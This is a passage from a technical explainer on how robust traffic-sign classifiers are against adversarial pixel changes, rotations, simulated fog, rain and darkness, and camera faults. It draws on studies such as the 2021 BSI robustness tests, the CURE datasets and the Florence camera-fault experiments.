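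A high average may also only reflect high accuracy on clean images. In tests by Hendrycks and Dietterich, the network ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean images, against 43.5% for the older AlexNet. On corrupted images it made, on average, about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. But when they measured how much accuracy each network lost through corruption, they found almost no improvement from the older generation to the newer one. The robustness score avoids part of this problem by leaving out images that the classifier gets wrong even when they are clean.

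The robustness score uses the classifier's result on the worst variation of each image in the test. This makes sense for an attacker who can choose the variation. It can be too harsh for natural causes, because voting over several readings may correct an error made at one angle, unless the sign is at that angle in every reading.

A classifier's accuracy can be much lower under the worst change to each image than under a random one. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image, rotating it by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to about 10% of its width. Standard classifiers did reasonably well under a random combination. But one classifier with 93% accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, classified only 3% of the images correctly under all 775 combinations.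 On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 76% to 31% under the same test.

### Limits on pixel changes

Much of the research on adversarial examples doesn't use rotations or weather at all. It limits how far the individual pixels may change. If *δ* is the difference between the altered image and the original, the two limits that matter most here are

$$\|\delta\|_0 \le k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

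The L0 limit on the left allows any change to at most *k* pixels. The L∞ limit on the right allows every pixel to change, but by no more than *ε*. A common value for *ε* is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A change this small is hard to see.

Such small changes can matter because the network adds up so many of them. Take a 32 by 32 colour image, with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and suppose that the lead of "50" over "80" is a simple weighted sum of those values, with weights of 0.04 or −0.04. An attacker lowers each value that supports "50" by 0.03 and raises each value that supports "80" by the same amount. The lead shrinks by

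$$3{,}072 \times 0.04 \times 0.03 \approx 3.7,$$

which is more than the lead of 3 in the softmax example earlier. If the 3,072 changes had the same size but random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by only about 0.07. Real networks aren't simple weighted sums, but this is one reason why a classifier can shrug off random noise and still fail under a computed change that is no larger.

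The tester cannot find that computed change by trying every possibility. Even if each value could only go up or down by a fixed amount, there would be 2 to the power of 3,072 combinations. Attack programs therefore use the network's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that most increases the error, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time.

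A network can look robust under FGSM and still lose much of its accuracy under PGD. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports tests of AlexNet on GTSRB with *ε* set to 0.03. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 94.28% to 92.95% under FGSM, and by about 47 percentage points under PGD.

Three numbers describe each combination of rotation and shift, so a tester can work through a grid of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues found that this exposed far more failures than following gradients did. The grid doesn't have to be very fine. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more than a coarser one.

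Neither pixel limit describes fog well. Suppose fog replaces half of the light from a sign with white haze. A black digit with a brightness of 20 out of 255 rises to about 138, and the white around it goes from 235 to 245. A person can still read the digit, but its change of 118 steps is far beyond the usual limit of eight. Raising the limit to 118 would also allow changes that erase the digit, since 108 steps are enough to turn the digit and its background the same grey. This is possible because the L∞ limit lets each pixel change independently, while fog changes all of them by a common rule.

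L∞ and L0 limits also describe stickers poorly. A sticker covering 8 by 8 pixels of a 32 by 32 image changes 64 pixels, possibly from white to black, so a small L∞ limit excludes it. An L0 limit of 64 pixels allows the sticker, but it also allows changes to 64 scattered pixels, including some that show the trees behind the sign.

Researchers often use these limits as a stand-in for changes that a person wouldn't notice, which is also questionable. A slight rotation looks harmless but changes many pixels a lot, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, while erasing a few important edges counts as a small change. If that erasure turned the 8 on an 80 sign into a 3, a classifier that still answered "80" would count as robust, although a person would read the sign as 30.

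These limits seem to be popular partly out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes a survey of 32 papers in which 27 used such limits, and half of those 27 used them because other papers had. Convenience is another reason, since most proof methods can handle pixel limits but have difficulty even with rotations. Berghoff and colleagues warn that a certificate based on pixel limits can create a false sense of security if nobody also tests the variations it leaves out.

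### The German study of 2021

Berghoff and his co-authors, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Zurich company LatticeFlow, applied the robustness score to two classifiers they had trained on the full GTSRB training set. The pre-trained model was Inception-v3, a large network already trained on ImageNet. It took images of 299 by 299 pixels and classified 99.0% of the test images correctly. The self-trained model was a smaller version trained only on GTSRB, which took images of 32 by 32 pixels and reached 97.4%.

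During training, the researchers varied the images at random by rotating them up to 15 degrees, changing their colours slightly, converting about one in ten to greyscale, and cropping them to between 60% and 100% of their original side length.

The tests covered four families of variation:

- image noise, in three forms
- changes to individual pixels, under an L0 or an L∞ limit
- geometric changes, namely rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing, blurring, sharpening and, for signs that keep their meaning, mirroring
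- colour changes, namely brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, conversion to grey and a reduced number of colours

They added two tests designed for traffic signs. One brightened some parts of the image and darkened others, as reflections might. The other placed a single sticker on the sign and varied the sticker's position, size and orientation.

The table gives the robustness scores in per cent. The last column compares each test with the training described above.

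| Variation | Self-trained | Pre-trained | Similar changes in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6 | 99.9 | Yes |
| Rotation | 97.6 | 99.5 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5 | 98.8 | No |
| Uniform brightness | 93.9 | 96.6 | Yes |
| Scaling | 89.0 | 96.9 | Enlargement only |
| A few pixels changed freely (L0) | 61.3 | 96.8 | No |
| All pixels changed slightly (L∞) | 53.5 | 2.1 | No |
| Uneven brightness | 37.4 | 56.1 | No |
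| One sticker | 33.8 | 27.2 | No |

Both models scored at least 93.9% for noise, rotation and uniform colour changes. Berghoff and colleagues think the differences between tests partly reflect what the training included, and the table mostly fits this. Noise is the exception, since both models scored well on it although the training didn't include it.

The pre-trained model was more accurate on clean images and did better in seven of the nine tests, but it failed almost completely when all pixels could change slightly. Its input size may be part of the reason. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, compared with 3,072 in a 32 by 32 image, so an attacker can combine far more small changes. The researchers name input resolution as one cause of the differences between the models, but they also say they accounted for it in the tests, so it can't be the only cause.

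The sticker scores look alarming, and they are easy to misread. A score of 33.8% does not mean that a random sticker fools the self-trained model two times out of three. It means that for two images out of three, the testers found at least one sticker that did. Suppose they tried 100 stickers on each image (a number chosen only for illustration) and every sticker had the same independent chance of causing an error. A chance of 1.1% would be enough, because

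$$(1 - 0.011)^{100} \approx 33\%.$$

A model could produce this result and still read most stickered signs correctly. The errors are still a problem where people put stickers on many signs, and a worse one where someone can search for a position that causes an error. The study did not test computed stickers, a stronger threat in which the printed pattern is also chosen to cause an error.

Uniform brightness changes are a special case of uneven ones, so a thorough test of uneven brightness can't give a higher score than a test of uniform brightness. Even so, the pre-trained model's drop from 96.6% to 56.1% is large. How much it matters on the road depends on how closely the patterns that cause failures resemble real shadows and reflections, which a robustness score doesn't measure.

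The researchers also looked at which images failed. The self-trained model's failures on the priority-road sign included groups with direct sunlight, very low brightness, an object in front of the sign, or a background similar to the sign. The winning committee in 2011 had also had difficulty with an overexposed priority-road sign. Such groups are probably more useful to an engineer than the score, because they show which photographs to collect next.

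### Two variations at once

A real sign may be off-centre in its crop, too small and blurred at once. Berghoff and colleagues therefore tested pairs of variations and found that most pairs gave lower scores than either variation alone. The score was 94.7% with shifting alone, 93.0% with scaling alone, and 85.5% with both.

One way to judge the last figure is to ask what it would be if the failures were independent. The share of images that survive both would be

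$$0.947 \times 0.930 \approx 88.1\%.$$

The measured score is 2.6 points lower. This gap can be only partly explained by shifting and scaling causing errors on different images. The classifier misread 5.3% of the images under shifting and 7.0% under scaling. Even if no image were in both groups, only 12.3% would have failed, leaving a score of 87.7%. The actual score was 85.5%, so at least 2.2% of the images must have been read correctly under every shift and every change of scale separately, and misread only when the two were combined. This assumes that the combined test used the same limits as the separate ones. Engstrom and colleagues also found images that a classifier misread only after both a rotation and a shift.

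The combination of rotation and blur behaved differently. Their separate scores were 96.1% and 96.9%, and the combined score was 93.5%, slightly above the 93.1% expected from independent failures. A manufacturer therefore has to test each combination, because its score can't be calculated from the separate scores. The 13 geometric and colour changes in the study make 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, and each change can also vary in strength.

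These figures can't be compared directly with the table above, because the researchers don't state which model they belong to, and the separate scores for scaling and rotation match neither model's earlier results.

### Comparing later work with the study

Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task, one dataset and two models, which they had trained with very limited resources. They expect the models in production cars to be more robust on average. Most of their tests covered natural, random variations, so specialised attacks would probably lower the scores further. Testing also can't give an absolute guarantee. They still conclude that it "seems audacious" to use models this brittle where safety or security is at stake, and they want compulsory test criteria.

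According to BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, the agency first investigated the question in a 2020 case study. In 2022 it began a project to develop requirements and test methods for auditing AI systems in vehicles, as a first step towards a technical guideline.

The scores are at least five years old and describe two research models, so they can't show how well today's cars read signs. They are more useful as a baseline, but a later study can claim an improvement on them only if it uses the same variations, limits and way of counting. The exact limits are in a separate technical report from 2020, and without them even similar results may not be comparable. In the 2025 tests of AlexNet, for example, PGD left about half of the originally correct images correct, which is close to the self-trained model's 53.5% under small changes to all pixels. These similar scores would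 not mean that the models are equally robust if one test allowed changes twice as large as the other.

A fair comparison also depends on what the networks were trained on. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained 108 networks on artificial sign images with ten kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and rain, and tested them on images with the same kinds. This suited their purpose of comparing sign designs under identical conditions. It measures how well a network can learn to handle a known corruption, whereas ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it.

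A single score also hides the point at which a classifier begins to fail. Two classifiers can have the same average over five strengths of blur even though one gets slowly worse and the other stays accurate until it fails abruptly. Berghoff and colleagues suggest plotting the results across the whole range of a variation. Artificial images make this easier because the tester can set the strength of the variation exactly. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), for example, uses three datasets of computer-generated German signs, each with a different amount of motion blur.

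## Fog, rain, darkness and dirt on the sign

Fog is the easiest kind of bad weather to add to a photograph, because a short formula describes most of its effect. Water droplets between the sign and the car scatter part of the sign's light away from the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which lays a grey veil over the picture. Let *J* be a pixel's brightness in clear air, *A* the brightness of the fog and *t* the share of the sign's light that gets through. The camera then records

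$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d},$$

where *d* is the distance to the sign in metres and *β* is the density of the fog. The exponential appears because every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light.

Weather reports describe fog by its visibility, the greatest distance at which a person can still make out a dark object against the sky. A common convention puts this point at 2% of the original contrast. For a visibility of 50 m, below which German law limits cars to 50 km/h, the density follows from

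$$e^{-50\beta} = 0.02 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{3.91}{50} \approx 0.078 \text{ per metre}.$$

At 30 m, *t* is about 0.10, so the sign keeps about 10% of its contrast. If the black digits have a brightness of 20, the white around them 235 and the fog 200, the camera records about 183 and 203. A difference of 215 steps has shrunk to 21. (Some meteorologists set the threshold at 5%. The same "50 m" then means thinner fog, and the sign keeps 17%.)

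The table shows how this changes as a car with the example camera, which has a focal length of 1,200 pixels, approaches a 60 cm sign.

| Distance | Width of the sign | Contrast left at 50 m visibility | Contrast left at 200 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 14 pixels | 2% | 38% |
| 30 m | 24 pixels | 10% | 56% |
| 20 m | 36 pixels | 21% | 68% |
| 10 m | 72 pixels | 46% | 82% |

A car at 50 km/h takes about 1.4 seconds to go from 30 m to 10 m from the sign, and the sign's contrast rises almost fivefold in that time. Fog therefore delays a reading more often than it prevents one. A short delay matters little for a speed-limit display, which may update after the car has passed the sign, but it matters more for a stop sign because braking from 50 km/h at a gentle 3 m/s² takes about 32 m.

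The veil itself does little harm inside the network, because the weights of the edge filter described in the first section add up to zero, so a constant added to every pixel cancels out. But fog also reduces contrast. The filter's output on the example edge falls from 540 to about 52, and the later layers were trained on the larger values. Software can restore the contrast by subtracting the image's average brightness and dividing by the spread in brightness, but this also magnifies the sensor's noise. Noise of two brightness steps is 1% of the contrast between digit and background in clear air, and 10% in this fog.

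The model assumes uniform fog in daylight. It leaves out the slight blur caused by scattering and the glare of headlamps in fog at night. It also applies to light intensities, but image files store values that the camera has already adjusted. Fog added to an image file is therefore only approximately right.

### Rain, snow, low sun and night

A large raindrop falls at about 8 m/s and so moves 8 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. In the example camera, that makes a streak 48 pixels long if the drop is 2 m away and 5 pixels long if it is 20 m away. The near streaks are out of focus and partly transparent. The distant ones merge into a haze that lowers contrast much as fog does. (Water on the windscreen distorts the picture in other ways and comes up with the camera faults.)

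Falling snowflakes are slower and more opaque than raindrops. Each one may hide a small patch of the sign in one video frame and uncover it in the next, so voting over several frames helps. Voting doesn't help with dirt or snow that sticks to the sign.

When the sun is low behind a sign, the camera shortens its exposure to suit the bright sky. The face of the sign looks dark in the image, and red, blue and black start to look alike, but the outline often becomes clearer because it stands out against the sky.

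At night, a sign may be the brightest object in an otherwise black picture, because its retroreflective coating sends light back towards its source and the car's camera is close enough to the headlamps to receive much of it. The sign may then be overexposed, as the priority-road sign was in the 2011 final. A sign outside the headlamp beam is dark, so the camera needs a long exposure, which adds motion blur. Dirt also impairs recognition more at night because it blocks the reflection.

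Signs that differ only in thin strokes should become ambiguous first in all of these conditions. At 30 m, the digits on a speed-limit sign have strokes one or two pixels wide, so a little blur can make a 3 look like an 8. Derestriction signs are probably even more vulnerable to fog, because many show grey symbols on white and have less contrast to lose. Danger signs come next. Their red triangle stays visible after the small picture inside it has blurred. Stop, yield and "no entry" signs stay recognisable longest, because their outline or one large shape identifies them. This order follows from the design of the signs and fits the confusions in the 2011 final. Low sun and overexposure change it somewhat, because they remove colour first and so affect signs such as the yellow priority-road diamond.

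### Adding bad weather to GTSRB

GTSRB contains only daytime images and has no weather labels, so researchers who want to test a classifier in heavy rain have to add the rain themselves. The simplest programs put the same veil or pattern over every image. *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software* (Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, 2019) describes a more realistic method developed at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering. The method covers seven "quality deficits" (rain, darkness, backlight, motion blur, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens and steam on the lens), but not fog or snow.

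The method models each deficit on how it looks in a photograph. Real rain streaks vary slightly in length and direction, and their opacity depends on their distance. Dirt is much more irregular, so the program creates its pattern with simplex noise, a formula for natural-looking random textures. It generates new streaks and dirt for every image, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise one fixed pattern. For motion blur, the program blends the image with a slightly shrunken copy of itself, which imitates the zoom effect of driving towards the sign.

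Next, the program sets the strength and appearance of the deficit to match the circumstances. Heavier rain produces more streaks and makes them longer and thicker. The wind and the car's direction determine their slant, and the surroundings determine the colour of the dirt (greenish in a forest, for example). To get realistic proportions, a tester can pick a time and place at random and look up the weather recorded for them.

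The examples in the paper range from "light rain" of 11.1 mm per hour in still air to "heavy rain" of 33.3 mm per hour in a storm. These labels are doubtful, because the German weather service counts 10 mm in an hour as heavy rain. It is also not yet known how many streaks best represent a given rainfall, so a test at "11.1 mm per hour" does not show how well a classifier would do in that much real rain.

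The program then builds two layers. The opacity layer records how strongly the deficit affects each pixel, and the colour layer records what the deficit looks like there. Dirt on the sign must not spill onto the trees behind it, so the program first separates the sign from its background, using the known outline of that type of sign. It then blends the layers with the image. If *α* is the opacity at a pixel and *C* the colour of the deficit, the result is

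$$I_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,I_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,C.$$

A white pixel with a brightness of 235 becomes 148 under brown dirt with a brightness of 90 and an opacity of 0.6. The fog model has the same form, with *α* = 1 − *t* and *C* = *A*, so the method could include fog if the program had the distance to the sign.

The last step combines several deficits in the order in which light meets them, first dirt on the sign, then darkness, then steam on the lens. Each stage passes information to the next, because the later effects depend on the earlier ones. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200, steam with a daytime brightness of 180 half covers it, and night reduces all brightness to a fifth. The pixel becomes 40 and the steam 36, which blend to 38. Adding daytime steam to the darkened image would give 110, which is far too bright for steam at night. Similarly, the program keeps a map of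 the sign's reflective parts and removes the dirty patches from it before simulating darkness.

Jöckel and colleagues present example pictures but no classifier results, so their work doesn't show whether a network fails on the same signs in simulated rain as in real rain. A later section covers how researchers at the institute have also used these deficits to estimate the uncertainty of a single reading.

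### What a cropped image leaves out

Fog density and streak length both depend on distance, which GTSRB doesn't record. Jöckel and colleagues set streak length using the size of the sign in the image as a substitute for distance. This is reasonable but inexact, because German round signs come in diameters of 42, 60 and 75 cm. In the example camera, a sign 24 pixels wide could be a 42 cm sign at 21 m or a 75 cm sign at 37.5 m. With a visibility of 50 m, the smaller sign would keep 19% of its contrast and the larger one 5%. A tester who assumes a diameter of 60 cm adds too much fog to the image of the smaller sign and too little to that of the larger one.

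Using one value of *t* for the whole crop can also make the background unrealistic. In such fog, trees 100 m behind the sign should almost vanish, while a wall directly behind it should look about as hazy as the sign. A single *t* leaves the trees too clear. Real fog could even make some signs easier to separate from a cluttered background, an effect this kind of simulation misses.

Darkness is even harder to imitate. Dividing every pixel value of a daytime photograph by five doesn't change how bright the sign is relative to its surroundings. At night, headlamps light the sign from the front, the surroundings go black, image noise increases and moving objects blur. Many classifiers also rescale the brightness of each image before processing it, which almost completely undoes a uniform darkening. A classifier can therefore do well on such a test even if it would fail on real night images.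 The reflection map in the Fraunhofer method accounts for some of the differences between day and night, but the direction of the light and the exposure time are still those of a daytime photograph.

### The CURE experiments

One way round the missing distance is to add the weather to the whole street scene and cut out the signs afterwards. *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) did this with Belgian street video, using the film-effects program Adobe After Effects to add 12 conditions at five levels of severity: rain, snow, haze, shadow, darkening, overexposure, two kinds of blur, noise, loss of colour, a dirty lens and codec errors, which displace parts of the picture. With a parallel set from a computer-generated city, the dataset has more than two million images of 14 types of sign.

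The researchers trained seven simple classifiers, including a small convolutional network, on 7,292 unaltered images. They tested them on 3,334 images at each level of each condition, or 200,040 in all. *From Snow to Rain* has the same number of images per level and appears to use the same set.

Severe blur and overexposure each lowered the accuracy of every classifier by at least 27%, and severe codec errors by at least 46%. Temel and colleagues explain that these conditions destroy or displace the structure of the sign. Most of the accuracy loss from rain occurred at the mildest level, because even that level put drops all over the scene. Under severe snow, all the classifiers had similar accuracy. The convolutional network lost relatively little accuracy in haze.

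Darkening the images reduced accuracy by a few per cent at most. The researchers attribute the small drop to the rescaling of brightness before classification, so the result is weak evidence about performance when driving at night.

A companion dataset, CURE-TSD, tests whether a system can both find signs and name them. It contains 5,733 videos of 300 frames each, made from 49 filmed scenes and 49 computer-generated ones. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) uses this dataset to compare the four best systems from a 2017 student competition. The winner found 32% of the signs, and 55% of its detections were right. Under severe conditions, the share of signs found was on average 28 percentage points lower. All four systems also did worse on smaller signs.

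The researchers set the levels by eye. Level 1 doesn't affect how well a person can see the signs, and level 5 makes small, distant signs nearly impossible to see. This makes the levels easy to understand, but they don't correspond to millimetres of rain or metres of visibility. Level 3 snow also isn't necessarily as severe as level 3 haze.

*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) looks more closely at the two best systems, using only the filmed scenes. One system first identifies the condition and adapts its video processing to it, while the other processes all videos the same way. The table gives the share of signs each system found over all five levels.

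| Condition | System that adapts to the condition | System that treats all videos alike |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 29% | 7% |
| Shadow | 23% | 6% |
| Darkening | 14% | 7% |
| Snow | 4% | 6% |
| Overexposure | 1% | 2% |
| Haze | 0% | 7% |
| Rain | 0% | 5% |

Averaged over the two systems, the share fell by 87% in rain, 79% in haze and 72% in snow. The systems differed sharply in haze, where the first system's share fell to zero and the second's barely changed. The second system isn't necessarily more robust, though. It found only 7% of the signs in clear video, presumably the largest and clearest ones, which haze affects least. The first system may also have failed for a reason other than the haze itself. It handles each condition separately, so a fault in its processing of hazy video could make it miss every sign.

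The clear-weather result is so low that the percentages can't predict what a modern car would do. Both systems had also trained on videos with the same 12 effects, whereas the *CURE-TSR* classifiers had trained only on clean images.

The haze may also have been fairly mild for nearby signs. Its strongest level includes an even grey layer with 50% opacity, which halves the contrast. Real fog would do the same to a sign 30 m away when visibility is about 170 m. The researchers added a denser patch by hand around the farthest point of each scene, so distant signs near it lost more contrast.

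Temel and colleagues call the filmed scenes "real", but software generated all the weather added to them. They report a high correlation between the results on filmed and computer-generated streets, which supports using artificial streets for such tests. The correlation can't validate the artificial weather, because the same program produced it in both cases.

### Newer models and natural weather

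Current networks are less affected by a loss of detail. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 models on sign images from around the world and scored crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels separately. The best model, CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, classified 95.3% of all images and 93.1% of the small crops correctly. For ResNet-50, an older design, the figures were 92.6% and 87.7%. Bad weather makes other problems worse besides small size, but the researchers did not score the collection's rain and fog photographs separately.

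Finding signs in bad weather remains difficult for some recent detectors. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) compares detection scores, which range from 0 to 1, for several kinds of object. The figures below are for a detector trained with additional altered images, a defence that a later section covers.

| Condition | Traffic signs | Vehicles |
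|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.338 | 0.576 |
| Fog | 0.140 | 0.558 |
| Snow | 0.106 | 0.480 |
| Night | 0.100 | 0.382 |
| Rain | 0.076 | 0.498 |

In fog, the score for signs fell by 59% and the score for vehicles by only 3%. In rain, they fell by 78% and 14%. This is probably because a car still covers many pixels at a distance where a sign covers only a few. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a camera that still detects vehicles in fog also detects signs.

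Tests in natural bad weather are rarer, because researchers have to wait for the weather and then label the recordings. Many researchers studying whole street scenes have also relied on artificial weather. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes consist of clear-weather photographs with fog or rain added. ACDC contains photographs taken in actual fog, rain, snow and darkness. Its labels mark which pixels belong to a traffic sign but don't give the type of sign, so researchers can't use it to test whether a classifier identifies signs correctly.

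Most of the newer natural data for sign reading were recorded at night. One example is the benchmark in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025). Mishra and colleagues trained their video system on night-time photographs from Indian roads and recorded four videos to evaluate it. The one filmed in rain has 12,247 frames and 6,168 labelled appearances of signs, though, as in GTSRB, the number of different signs is much smaller.

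The largest test under natural conditions comes from the chip maker Qualcomm. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* describes a system that combines a camera with lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses, and tracks each sign from frame to frame. In over 2,500 hours of driving in more than 60 countries, the system missed 0.49% of the signs that people had labelled. It missed 0.72% in fog and 0.52% in clear weather, and 0.17% at night and 0.67% by day.

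These results differ from the simulated ones most clearly for darkness. Artificial darkening barely affected the *CURE-TSR* classifiers but cut the share of signs found in CURE-TSD by 41% on average, whereas Qualcomm's system missed fewer signs at night than by day. Retroreflection probably explains much of this. Lidar emits its own light, which the coating on a sign reflects back unusually strongly, and in the camera image the sign appears bright against a dark background. Artificially darkening a daytime video reproduces neither effect.

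Sign detection got worse in both artificial haze and natural fog, but the drop was much larger in artificial haze, where the share of signs found fell by 79%. In natural fog, Qualcomm's system missed about 1.4 times as many signs as in clear weather but still found more than 99% of signs.

This difference doesn't show that simulation exaggerates fog by that much, because the systems and tests also differed. The CURE-TSD systems date from 2017, used only a camera and performed poorly even in clear weather. Qualcomm's system has a second sensor and can probably find a sign in one frame that it missed in another. Its drives in fog may also have included little dense fog, since people avoid driving in it. The Qualcomm figures cover only finding signs, not reading them.

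A direct comparison would test one classifier on the same signs in real and simulated fog. ACDC is a useful model because it pairs each photograph taken in bad conditions with one of the same place in normal conditions. A tester could photograph signs along a fixed route on clear and foggy days, measure the visibility and the distance to each sign, and add fog of the same density to the clear pictures. If the classifier then misread the same signs in the real and simulated fog, the simulation would be good enough to replace some of the driving.

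## Faults of the camera itself

A faulty camera can spoil the picture of a sign even on a clear day, and it may keep doing so until someone cleans or repairs it. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) tested how such faults affect sign recognition. They simulated 13 faults taken from Secci and Ceccarelli's earlier analysis of how each part of a vehicle camera can fail.

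### From the glass to the image processor

Light first passes through the windscreen and the lens. The lens focuses on the distant road, so it can't form a sharp image of anything on the glass just in front of it. Suppose the lens opening is 3 mm wide and a speck of dirt 1 mm across sits on the windscreen, 50 mm away. In the example camera, with its focal length of 1,200 pixels, the speck casts a blurred shadow with a width of

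$$1{,}200 \times \frac{3 + 1}{50} = 96 \text{ pixels}.$$

That is wider than most signs in the picture. But the speck blocks only about a ninth of the light entering the lens, so a sign behind it looks slightly darker and stays readable. A splash of mud wider than the lens opening can hide the sign completely.

Water and ice on the glass bend light as well as block it. A drop replaces part of the view with a displaced, blurred one, and ice crystals displace and blur the view in many directions at once. The tiny droplets in condensation scatter light and spread a pale haze over the picture. This haze looks like fog but, unlike fog, doesn't thin as the car approaches the sign. A scratch does the most harm when the sun or a headlamp shines on it, because it then spreads a streak of light across the picture. A lens that is out of focus blurs the whole picture.

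The aperture and the exposure time determine how much light reaches the sensor. Many car cameras have a fixed aperture and vary only the exposure time. Too little light usually does less damage than too much. For example, a sign might have black digits with a brightness of 20 on a white background with a brightness of 235. If a fault divides these values by ten, they become 2 and about 23, and software can increase the remaining contrast, though it also amplifies the noise. If a fault multiplies them by 15, both exceed 255, the highest value a pixel can store, so the digits and the background are recorded as the same white and no software can separate them.

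A colour filter, called a Bayer filter, covers the sensor's cells. Without it, the picture turns grey, and a red ring differs from a blue one only in brightness. Dead cells on the sensor leave black dots, a failed column leaves a black line, and faulty read-out electronics can cover the picture with stripes, known as banding.

The image processor can fail at several steps. If it doesn't fill in each pixel's two missing colours, a step called demosaicing, the picture remains a mosaic of red, green and blue dots. If it doesn't suppress noise, the picture is grainy, especially in poor light. If it doesn't correct chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens bends each colour by a slightly different amount, edges have coloured fringes. These are usually widest far from the centre of the picture, where roadside signs appear as the car gets close.

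### Faults that stay and faults that pass

A scratch, a dead pixel or a missing colour filter lasts until someone replaces the part. Other faults come and go. A loose connector may cause banding for a second and then work for a week, and condensation may return every cold morning. Dirt builds up and plastic lenses cloud over gradually, which makes these faults hard to detect because each day's pictures look only slightly worse than the previous day's, and a factory inspection takes place before the faults develop.

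Voting over several frames works best when errors are independent. Suppose raindrops falling through the air cause a misreading in 10% of frames, independently each time. The chance that at least two of three frames are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%.$$

If a permanent fault makes the classifier misread 10% of signs in every frame, the vote is wrong for the same 10%.

Many permanent faults fall between these extremes, because the sign moves across the picture while the fault stays in place. A sign 3 m to the side of the camera's line of travel appears 120 pixels from the centre at a distance of 30 m and 240 pixels at 15 m. At 30 m the sign is 24 pixels wide, and at 50 km/h and 25 frames a second it moves only about two pixels per frame, so it takes about ten frames to pass a dead column. Three consecutive frames during that time would all show the line across the sign,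 but readings spread over the whole approach would include clear views.

A fault that affects the whole picture, such as missing colour or bad focus, leaves no clear area for the sign to move into. Missing noise reduction is unusual because the fault is permanent but the noise changes from frame to frame, so combining frames can still help if each one retains some trace of the sign.

### The Florence experiment

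Atif and colleagues used GTSRB, the Italian dataset DITS and the Belgian dataset BelgiumTSC. They took three networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained them on unaltered sign images. The networks were AlexNet, which has eight layers, InceptionV3, which has 48, and MobileNetV2, a lightweight design with 53. They then applied each fault in turn to every test image. Most faults came in several versions, such as eight levels of brightness or 36 patterns of dirt, for a total of 103.

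The researchers compared reading a single image with reading a window of three images of the same sign. In the window method, the network gives each image a probability for each of the eight classes, and a second, simpler classifier turns the resulting 24 numbers into one answer. Unlike a plain vote, the second classifier can use the network's confidence in each reading and learn which errors the network tends to make. The researchers tried six types of second classifier, and nearest-neighbour usually did best.

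On unaltered images, the best single-image accuracy was 99.35% for German signs, 96.03% for Italian signs and 99.72% for Belgian signs. With windows, at least one network reached 100% on each dataset. The table shows the drop in accuracy from these figures, in percentage points, under the most harmful version of each fault.

| Fault (versions) | German, one image | German, window | Italian, one image | Italian, window | Belgian, one image | Belgian, window |
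|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatic aberration (1) | 0.02 | 0 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Condensation (3) | 1.91 | 0 | 2.85 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Dirt (36) | 2.31 | 0 | 11.56 | 5.00 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| No demosaicing (1) | 3.08 | 0 | 18.64 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 1.80 |
| Banding (3) | 4.69 | 0.72 | 5.87 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Blur (11) | 4.76 | 0 | 18.03 | 21.00 | 13.49 | 12.10 |
| Dead pixels (6) | 11.82 | 0 | 11.13 | 7.00 | 6.03 | 3.24 |
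| Raindrops on the lens (5) | 12.98 | 0.24 | 17.00 | 12.00 | 13.33 | 11.38 |
| No colour (1) | 13.22 | 0.72 | 14.84 | 3.00 | 39.92 | 35.33 |
| Ice (4) | 26.45 | 2.39 | 59.88 | 40.66 | 39.40 | 37.49 |
| Wrong brightness (8) | 40.15 | 6.93 | 60.14 | 51.00 | 67.30 | 62.04 |
| Broken lens (15) | 52.48 | 11.22 | 35.37 | 21.96 | 53.17 | 46.95 |
| No noise reduction (9) | 57.40 | 37.71 | 64.36 | 60.00 | 76.97 | 77.25 |

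On GTSRB, windows kept 100% accuracy under every version of six faults: blur, chromatic aberration, condensation, dead pixels, dirt and missing demosaicing. On the other two datasets, a window with one network achieved this only for chromatic aberration. Wrong brightness, a broken lens, ice and missing noise reduction remained hard. Some versions of these faults are extreme. The brightest images are almost white, and the researchers note that people might not recognise the signs in them either.

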